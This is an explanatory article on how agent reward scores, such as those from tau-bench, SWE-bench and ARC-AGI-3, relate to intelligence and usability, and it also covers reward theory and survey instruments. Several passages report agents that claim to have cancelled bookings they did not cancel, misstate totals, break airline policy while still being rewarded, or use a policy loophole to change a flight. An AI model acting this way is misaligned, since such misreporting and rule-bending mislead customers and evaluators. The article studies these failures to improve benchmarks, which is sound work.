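# Whether an agent's reward score captures the intelligence and user-friendliness that evaluators care about

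## What a reward score records and what evaluators look for

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal by acting, observing the result and choosing its next action. Most current agents are built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write language. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the rest of the agent as a loop around the model, in which the agent observes its surroundings, plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, updates its memory and verifies what it has done. Older agents that learned to play games or steer robots use a similar loop without language.

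Developers usually compare agents by reward score. They give each agent a task in a controlled environment, such as a game or a mock booking system, and compute the score from the result. One complete attempt, such as one game or one conversation with a customer, is called an episode. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial".

People who assess agents, such as customers or fellow players, usually want them to behave intelligently and be easy to work with, as well as finish tasks. How much a reward score can reflect these qualities depends on what it is computed from.

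### Three ways to compute a score

In a game, the rules determine the score. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which the players build five coloured stacks in ascending order, and the team earns one point for every card it places, up to 25. A program adds up these points to get the episode's score, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ, where each term is the points earned at one step and *t* is the last step of the game. A total of 21 shows how far the stacks grew, but not whether one player's hints confused the other.

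Customer service has no natural points, so the designers of a test have to decide what counts as success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) around an online shop and an airline. A user simulator, which is a second language model, plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent talks to this customer, consults the company's written policy, and looks up or changes records. When the conversation ends, a program computes

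*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The factor *r*_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the task's author recorded as correct. The factor *r*_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Because the two multiply, a failure on either makes the whole score 0.

In one of the shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent scores 1 if its only change to the database is returning the bottle, with the refund going to the right card, and if its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. How often it consults the records and how it otherwise words its replies do not affect the score.

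An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, as *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out. Only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled, which is a good reason to check it instead of the conversation. Some benchmarks check more than the end state. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox also checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events, and AppWorld checks for changes that nobody asked for.

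For coding agents, the score usually comes from unit tests, short programs that each run a piece of the software and check the result. For example, if a login page accepts an empty password, a test for that bug submits one and passes only if the software rejects it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problem reports in public software projects. According to Anthropic, a repair must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. A repair that does this scores 1, whether its code is tidy or tangled.

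Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so developers repeat each task and average the scores. When every score is 0 or 1, the average is the success rate, so three successes in four attempts give 0.75. Yao and colleagues add a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. They estimate it by dividing the number of ways to pick *k* successful attempts by the number of ways to pick any *k* attempts. With three successes in four attempts and *k* = 2, that is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. A company that serves thousands of customers has good reason to prefer pass^k, because it shows when an agent succeeds only some of the time. But pass^k is calculated from the same 0-or-1 scores, so it omits whatever they omit.

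### Intelligence and user-friendliness

Evaluators have no agreed definition of an intelligent agent. In practice, they call an agent intelligent if it makes sensible choices, adapts when circumstances change, and avoids pointless actions. An agent that looks up the same record four times, or repeats a command that has just failed, seems unintelligent even if it finishes the task.

User-friendliness covers how much effort the exchange took for the user, how clear the agent's messages were and whether the user would use the agent again. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) put real people in the customer's role and surveyed them on efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them, the smoothness of the exchange and willingness to reuse the agent.

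Intelligence and user-friendliness overlap, since repeating a question is both unintelligent and tiresome. But an agent can have one without the other. It may find a clever solution but explain it so badly that the customer gives up, or it may be patient and clear but make a foolish choice.

Intelligence and user-friendliness are *constructs*, qualities that people have to infer from measurements because they cannot observe them directly. Psychologists had the same problem with personality, and the terms used here come from psychological testing. A *proxy metric* is something countable that stands in for the construct. A *criterion* is the measurement against which researchers check the proxy, which for agents is usually a human judgement. For example, if a developer uses the number of questions an agent asks to gauge how easy it is to use, that number is the proxy, and customers' ratings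 could be the criterion.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe it as how far a benchmark score supports a claim about the thing of interest. Their 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models, most of them broader or simpler than agent tests. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching against a correct answer, and 13% used human ratings. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers nevertheless tend to report results as if the score and the ability were the same.

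### Three agents and a flight booking

A hypothetical example shows two ways a score can differ from an evaluator's judgement. An airline lets passengers change the date of a flight but not the destination. A passenger booked to Boston on Tuesday wants to travel on Thursday instead, and two agents handle this request in separate episodes.

The two-question agent finds the booking, asks whether she prefers the morning or the afternoon flight, tells her the extra cost and asks her to confirm. Then it makes the change. The eleven-question agent asks for her booking number, asks for it again three messages later, asks for her seat preference although she has not mentioned seats, and recites the baggage rules twice. Then it makes the same change. Both final databases match the recorded answer, so both agents score 1.

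Another passenger wants to change his destination from Boston to Chicago and keep the same date. The refusing agent looks up the booking, explains that the airline does not allow a change of destination, and leaves the record alone, as the policy requires. But the person who wrote this task overlooked the rule and recorded a database with the Chicago flight in it as the correct answer. The refusing agent scores 0 because its database does not match the recorded one, while an agent that broke the rule would have scored 1.

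### Mismeasured success

The refusing agent did its job, but its score records a failure. This is mismeasured success, because the score is wrong about what it is meant to record. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the term "outcome validity" for the opposite condition, in which a positive result truly indicates that the agent succeeded at the task.

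τ-bench has errors of this kind. A table in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists airline tasks whose expected action breaks the stated policy, including a change of destination and several cancellations without a qualifying reason. Princeton's *Benchmark* page includes only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because the rest were removed for wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or other faults. But agents that correctly refuse a request usually still receive the reward. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 81% of the conversations that people judged to have ended in a properly explained refusal received a reward of 1.

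The score can also overstate an agent's ability. Zhu and colleagues tested a trivial agent that returned only empty responses, which would have left a customer without an answer. When a task calls for a refusal, doing nothing leaves the database in the right state. The empty agent succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues blame the design of the tasks, which an agent could pass without knowing any ticketing rules.

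*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines subtler cases, 63 airline episodes that earned full reward even though an LLM judge (a language model that grades behaviour in place of a person) had flagged a breach of procedure. Closer analysis confirmed 60 of the judge's 63 objections. In one episode, the agent changed a passenger's destination airport against the policy, which the refusing agent had declined to do.

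Unit tests can also reject valid repairs or accept wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid repair. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening, but a year later 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

Even a careful answer key can produce a disputed score when people disagree about what counts as success. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the model acts as an airline's service agent for a distressed customer. Under the answer key, the correct response was to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead found an indirect way to change the flight that the wording of the policy left open, and it scored 0. Anthropic regards this as a better solution for the user.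 But the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the company's documentation as saying that the model stopped doing this once the policy said explicitly that it was meant to block every path to a modification. Whether the 0 was a mistake depends on whether the agent was supposed to satisfy the customer, who got what he wanted, or the airline, which may not have.

Repairing a benchmark does not always resolve ambiguities in its policy. The later τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds that two of them depend on the same ambiguous clause of the policy and now have opposite answers, one allowing a workaround and the other requiring a refusal. The maintainers had rewritten individual tasks but had not changed the clause.

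### Unmeasured quality

The two-question agent and the eleven-question agent both changed the booking correctly, so both deserve their score of 1. They differ in the quality of their conversations, which the database check doesn't measure, so correcting the answer key wouldn't reveal the difference.

The omission is partly deliberate. Yao and colleagues wanted a check that allowed many different conversations to lead to the same result. Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produces more than the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. A test that required a fixed sequence of steps would penalize those approaches. But a test that checks only the result scores a roundabout path the same as a direct one.

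Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *PIPA* that task completion should not stand in for an agent's overall effectiveness, because users experience the whole process and will not necessarily be more pleased with an agent that completes more tasks. They propose that developers also report measures such as the number of conversation turns, internal steps and failed tool calls. Anthropic gives the example of combining a ten-turn limit with a check that the agent has resolved the customer's problem. The eleven-question agent would fail that limit if each question took a turn, but so would an agent that asked eleven necessary questions about a complicated family booking. A count of turns is therefore only a proxy for ease of use and needs checking against people's judgements.

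The two gaps need different fixes. Correcting the answer key would raise the refusing agent's score from 0 to 1 and leave the other two agents tied. Asking passengers to rate their conversations would probably separate the two-question agent from the eleven-question agent, but it would not correct the answer key. Weak agreement between scores and human ratings does not show which gap is responsible, so someone has to read the episodes to find out.

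Whether a reward score is wrong or only leaves a quality unmeasured also depends on how broadly one defines success. In another episode in *Beyond Task Completion*, the agent told the customer that a total was $282 when the records implied $542, and it still received full reward. That score was wrong if success includes telling the customer the correct total. If success means only a correct database, the score was right but didn't measure the agent's accuracy.

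Human ratings also depend on who gives them. The passenger who wanted to fly to Chicago may well rate the agent poorly for refusing, since he did not get his flight and has no reason to care about the airline's rules. A specialist who knew the policy would approve of the same conversation. Even a perfect check would then disagree with one of them, because they judge the agent by different criteria.

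## Whether a score could define intelligence or ease of use in principle

A better-designed score might capture what current benchmarks omit. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, rests on a stronger claim, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that whatever people mean by a goal or a purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total (the average over chance) of a single number that the agent receives over time. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver and colleagues went further and proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward.

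*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines Sutton's claim with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI, and some reward would express an airline's goal of having a sensible and courteous agent.

### Intelligence as reward in every environment

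Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the agent's intelligence. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
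- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The formula covers only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
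- Σ adds up the results for all such environments that a computer program can describe.

The weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves with every extra bit in the program that describes the environment, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about a millionth. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

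Adding up scores from many environments also reduces the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one, handing over the note whenever the player answers yes. By the thirteenth round, yes is clearly the sensible answer, but it gets the player shot. A player too dim to notice the pattern might answer no and survive. The dim player would score higher in this game alone, but the weighted sum gives higher scores to players who learn from evidence.

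Narrow skill also leads to a low sum. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get very little reward outside chess, so a crude program that just remembers which actions have led to reward would get a higher Υ.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, as a step towards a practical test. But an approximation is only useful if Υ itself is well defined, and critics doubt that it is.

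### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that the choice of machine hardly matters, because a second machine can use a translating program to run any program written for the first. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator, which they expect to be small for any reasonable machine.

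But *K* is an exponent, so a translator only 20 bits long can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any computable agent, however foolish, there are weights under which it does about as well as any agent can. These weights give a very large share to one environment, which behaves normally as long as the player does what the chosen agent would do, and gives no reward ever again after the first departure.

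Leike and Hutter mainly target AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible Υ. AIXI's Υ falls almost to the minimum under a suitably different machine, and any computable agent can come close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. They conclude that Υ is "entirely subjective" unless someone can justify a natural choice of machine.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), offers a partial remedy, a "symmetric" set of weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly 1/2. This gives the scale a fixed reference point but does not settle which machine to use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Both criticisms concern how much each environment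 should count, not the use of reward.

Whether the score captures ease of use also depends on the weights. The formula allows an environment that contains an airline customer and rewards the agent for her approval. But a program that simulates a customer would be very long, so her approval would contribute almost nothing to Υ. An airline would need to give far more weight to environments with customers, and its score would then measure something closer to good service than to general intelligence.

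### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of benchmarks, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than skill itself. An agent can perform well because its makers built in the answers or gave it enormous amounts of practice.

Legg and Hutter partly agree. They note that trying a vast number of solutions may need little intelligence, and that intelligence seems to lie in learning quickly. Their sum counts reward from the first action, so an agent that learns slowly can lose reward. But it gives the same credit to an agent that learned the answer quickly and one that already had it. This is a modest problem for the formula, because nobody could prepare an agent for every computable environment, but a serious one for a benchmark with a few dozen tasks, which developers can prepare for.

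The ARC Prize Foundation tried to put learning efficiency into a score. Its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls efficiency fundamental to measuring intelligence. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and two sets of 55 that the foundation does not release for general use, which makes those sets harder to prepare for.

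*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. For each level that the agent completes, the program divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the agent took, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the level score is (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%. An agent that takes 200 actions gets 1%. Level scores are capped at 115%. Later levels count for more in the game score, which ranges from 0 to 100%. Exploratory actions count too, so *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the rule as a quadratic penalty on exploration.

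Scores rose quickly in 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can carry over between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with two settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

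The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, show an even larger effect. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score is 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every provider's model the same simple interface and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score is 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but every setting passed 96% with the Provider Adapter harness. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, so the same model counts as a different agent in each harness.

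With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize staff found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines that could solve the games to still need more exploration than people. The efficiency term may therefore separate such models less than its designers had hoped.

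The score measures efficiency only by the number of actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. A score based on money would have compared the agent with humans very differently.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games involve no customer or partner, so they provide no evidence about ease of use.

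### A preference that step-by-step reward cannot express

Even with an agreed set of environments, the usual kind of reward cannot express some reasonable preferences. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

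Suppose a bilingual customer is equally happy with English or Spanish but dislikes a mixture. The agent sends her two messages, a greeting and a confirmation. The greeting earns *a* in English and *b* in Spanish, and the confirmation earns *c* in English and *d* in Spanish. The four possible conversations have these totals:

| Greeting | Confirmation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | *a* + *c* |
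| Spanish | Spanish | *b* + *d* |
| English | Spanish | *a* + *d* |
| Spanish | English | *b* + *c* |

The two consistent conversations contain the same four rewards as the two mixed ones, so

(*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*) = (*a* + *d*) + (*b* + *c*)

Suppose both consistent conversations receive the highest possible total, *M*. Both sides of the equation then equal 2*M*. Neither mixed conversation can receive more than *M*, so each must receive exactly *M*. Any reward that makes both consistent conversations optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too. The equation also rules out the weaker requirement that both consistent conversations score higher than both mixed ones.

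Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. Swapping the action names in one state turns their case into this one. They mention a similar task in which a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it never turns.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments. Under nearly every condition they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists.

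Consistency matters to people who work with agents. Hanabi players can agree on either of two meanings for a hint, but a partner who switches between them is useless. A reward can capture consistency if it depends on the history of the episode. For example, an agent that greets a user and later gives a confirmation could receive a reward of 1 if it uses the same language both times and 0 otherwise. Developers can get the same result by treating "confirming after an English greeting" and "confirming after a Spanish greeting" as separate states.

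The drawback of history-based rewards is that there are too many possible histories. Two choices at each of twenty messages produce just over a million, and an agent would see few of them often enough to learn their value. This is a reason to avoid such rewards in training, but it matters much less in grading, where a program only has to score the conversation that took place. τ-bench already searches all of the agent's messages for the information the customer needed, so the proof does not explain why τ-bench's score leaves out repeated questions.

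### When a suitable reward exists

Bowling and colleagues set out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to express them. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
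- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four conditions hold, each history has a numerical utility, and the person always prefers the option with the higher average utility. A designer can then reward each step with the amount by which it raises the utility. If an empty history has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the complete history. So any preference that meets the four conditions has a matching reward, although that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

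A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal *γ*-indifference. Under it, the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* is

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and *γ*(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it, but cannot reverse it. The bilingual customer breaks this rule, because she prefers an English confirmation after an English greeting and a Spanish one after a Spanish greeting.

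It is less clear whether evaluators meet the first four conditions. An evaluator may be unable to say whether a brilliant but curt agent is better than a patient but ordinary one, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. Vamplew and colleagues argue, in a reply to Silver and colleagues, that a single number is not enough.

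Firm limits cause a related problem. Suppose a company wants its agents to resolve as many cases as possible, provided that the average customer rating is at least 4 out of 5. It can choose among three agents:

| Agent | Cases resolved | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 4 |
| Brisk | 90% | 3 |
| Patient | 50% | 5 |

The company prefers the steady agent to the brisk one because the brisk agent's rating is too low. But its preference changes if the patient agent handles half the conversations. With the steady agent handling the other half, the company reaches 55% resolved and a rating of 4.5. With the brisk agent instead, it reaches 70% and a rating of exactly 4, so it prefers the brisk agent. This reversal violates independence, so no score that the company averages over conversations can represent its preferences. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a more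 abstract example.

A defender of the single number can answer that the company should decide how much ratings matter relative to resolved cases, such as by counting one rating point as equal to 20 percentage points of resolved cases. That would restore independence, but the company would then have to accept an average rating below 4 whenever the brisk agent resolved enough extra cases. Companies that treat 4 as a firm minimum would reject this. They could use several rewards at once, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of rewards can always pick out a given set of acceptable behaviours, provided that the agent does not act at random. But several rewards do not always rank two agents, because each agent may score higher on a different reward.

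### Ease of use as three measurements

Usability researchers faced the problem of combining measures long before AI agents existed. The international standard ISO 9241-11 describes usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals, in a particular setting, with effectiveness (whether and how well they achieve the goals), efficiency (how much time or effort it takes) and satisfaction (how they feel about using the product). A benchmark score such as τ-bench's mostly measures effectiveness.

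If the three rose and fell together, that might be enough. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk tested part of this assumption in *Measuring usability* (2000), where 87 people solved 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming problems. The correlation between how long people took and how good their solutions were was negligible. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between two measures, and 1 a perfect one.)

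Hornbæk and Law later pooled 73 studies. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) reports that they found an average correlation of about 0.2 between usability measures. The correlation was 0.25 between effectiveness and efficiency, 0.20 between efficiency and satisfaction, and 0.16 between effectiveness and satisfaction. A correlation of 0.16 means that one measure accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other, so researchers could infer very little about people's satisfaction from whether they succeeded.

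In *A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics Into a Single Score*, however, Sauro and Kindlund (2005) found that the components of usability were correlated in four data sets with 1,860 task observations, and proposed a single score that weights them equally. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) describes a replication of Hornbæk and Law's analysis on a large set of industrial usability studies, which found strong correlations. The 2009 study also found evidence of one general usability factor, with an objective and a subjective side. The strength of the correlations therefore seems to depend on which studies researchers pool and how they measure each component. All this work concerned people using products, which is not quite the same as asking an agent to do a task.

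Weak correlations do not rule out a single score. *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability* distinguishes constructs whose parts should rise and fall together from constructs that people build from parts that may be independent. Usability could be the second kind, like a student's overall grade. In that case, the choice of weights can decide which agent scores higher. If the company converts its ratings to percentages and weights them equally with the percentage of cases resolved, the brisk and patient agents both average 75%. Giving more weight to resolved cases puts the brisk agent ahead, while favoring ratings puts the patient agent ahead. The standard's three components do not determine which weighting is right.

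### Possible scores and existing scores

A score that captures what one evaluator wants exists if her preferences meet the first four conditions, but she may have no practical way to write it down. Bowling and colleagues' procedure for constructing a Markov reward starts by sorting every possible combination of action and observation by preference. That is feasible in a small game, but in customer service each observation can be a message in the customer's own words, and nobody could list them all. Abel and colleagues note that even in simple settings, it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

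An airline could avoid the problem by using each customer's rating as the reward. That score would measure satisfaction directly, but it would require a person in every test conversation and would penalize an agent for correctly refusing to change a passenger's destination.

The scores in use are easier to compute because they check only what a program can verify. Their designers could still add other criteria. For example, if τ-bench deducted 0.1 each time an agent asked for information it already had, the eleven-question agent would score below the two-question agent. The right deduction depends on how much customers mind being asked twice, which designers can find out only by asking them.

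## How people's judgements of an agent are measured

An airline that wants to know how much customers mind an agent asking them the same thing twice has to decide whom to survey, what to show them and how to turn their answers into a number. Researchers mostly use rating scales, side-by-side comparisons, standard questionnaires and holistic review by an expert.

### Ratings and comparisons

After her conversation with the agent, a passenger answers a question such as "How satisfied were you?" by picking a number on a rating scale, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The agent's result is the average of all passengers' ratings. If she instead rates how much she agrees with a statement, the scale is called a Likert scale.

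People use the same rating scale differently. Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020), in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, had 36 people interact with a small rolling robot shaped like BB-8 from Star Wars. The researchers expected that someone hoping for the film character might give low ratings throughout, while someone with few expectations might give high ones. So they compared each person's ratings of one robot behaviour and another.

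In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two agents' work on the same task and says which is better, or that they tie. The result is a win rate. An agent that wins 60 comparisons out of 100, ties 10 and loses 30 has a win rate of 65% if each tie counts as half a win. Public leaderboards often convert such results into points, as chess federations do. On the usual chess scale, an agent with a lead of *d* points has an expected win rate of

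1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a win rate of 65% corresponds to a lead of about 108 points.

Comparisons reduce the problem of strict and lenient raters, because each rater applies the same standard to both agents. But they show only which agent is better, and both may be bad. They also take a lot of work when the rater must hold a whole conversation with each agent. Scheunemann and colleagues let every participant try three robot behaviours, in varying order, and then asked which they would choose to meet again. The behaviours got 11, 7 and 13 votes, and five people had no preference, so there was no clear favourite.

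### Standard questionnaires

A questionnaire asks several questions about the same quality and combines the answers, so one misread question has less effect on the result. The best-known questionnaire for ease of use is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke published in 1996. Users rate ten statements about a product from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex".

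For a favourable statement, the researcher subtracts 1 from the answer. For an unfavourable one, she subtracts the answer from 5. She then adds up the points and multiplies by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100. A passenger might rate the two-question agent like this:

| Statements | Answers | Conversion | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 | answer − 1 | 16 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 5 − answer | 15 |

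Her score is (16 + 15) × 2.5 = 77.5, which is not a percentage. Jeff Sauro's review of about 500 studies found an average of 68, so her score is above average. Someone who ticks 5 for every statement without reading gets 50, because the favourable and unfavourable statements cancel out.

Brooke wrote the scale for products, and some of its statements suit agents poorly. One is that the user would like to use the system frequently, which makes little sense for an airline's agent that most passengers need once or twice a year.

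Many researchers measure perceived intelligence with the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for robots. Raters place the robot on a five-point scale between pairs of opposite words. The pairs for perceived intelligence include "Incompetent–Competent" and "Foolish–Sensible", and those for likeability include "Unfriendly–Friendly" and "Unpleasant–Pleasant". The score for each quality is the average of its ratings. The questionnaire also covers anthropomorphism (how human the robot seems), animacy (how alive it seems) and perceived safety.

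Critics doubt that the Godspeed questionnaire measures five separate qualities. Factor analysis identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and these groups should match the qualities the questionnaire is meant to measure. Scheunemann and colleagues describe an earlier factor analysis with 215 participants in which the questions about anthropomorphism and animacy, which share a word pair, did not separate properly. One of the three questions about perceived safety was grouped with the animacy questions. Scheunemann and colleagues add that some word pairs, such as "Machinelike–Humanlike", are not really opposites, which makes them hard to answer.

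Likeability and perceived intelligence, the Godspeed qualities closest to user-friendliness and intelligence, mostly did form separate groups, so the criticism applies least to them. But a well-separated quality may still predict people's choices poorly. Scheunemann and colleagues tested which scores best predicted the robot behaviour each participant wanted to meet again. Warmth and competence, from a newer questionnaire, the Robotic Social Attribute Scale, were better predictors than any of the five Godspeed qualities. The result may not carry over to a customer-service agent, since the robot could do little more than roll, spin and wobble.

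### Internal consistency

Questions about the same quality should get similar answers. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which compares how much people's totals vary with how much their answers to the single questions vary:

α = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances ÷ variance of the totals)

Here *k* is the number of questions, and variance is a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. Suppose four passengers rate an agent on three Godspeed pairs:

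| Passenger | Foolish–Sensible | Incompetent–Competent | Ignorant–Knowledgeable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The variances of the three questions are 3.33, 1.67 and 1.33, which add up to 6.33. The variance of the totals is larger, at 17.67, because passengers who gave one high answer gave others too. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 6.33 ÷ 17.67), or 0.96. If the answers had been unrelated, the variance of the totals would have equalled the sum of the three variances, and alpha would have been 0.

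Alpha can fall below 0. If the form printed the last pair as "Knowledgeable–Ignorant" and nobody reversed the answers, the totals would be 12, 10, 9 and 7, and alpha would be −0.69. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had 32 people use Godspeed to rate a text agent, a voice agent and a robot, all running on the same language model. Alpha for perceived safety was −0.27 because "surprised" was at the same end of the scale as "relaxed" and "calm" in the other pairs. Reversing that pair raised alpha to 0.72. Scheunemann and colleagues had dropped a nearly identical pair for the same reason.

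### Scales for cooperation and teaming

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires that measure whether an agent was a good partner, which neither Godspeed nor the System Usability Scale does. Both use answers from 1 to 6. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers the partner's behaviour in a single task, with statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the rater and the agent felt like a team, and has three parts, about the team, the partner and the rater's own contribution.

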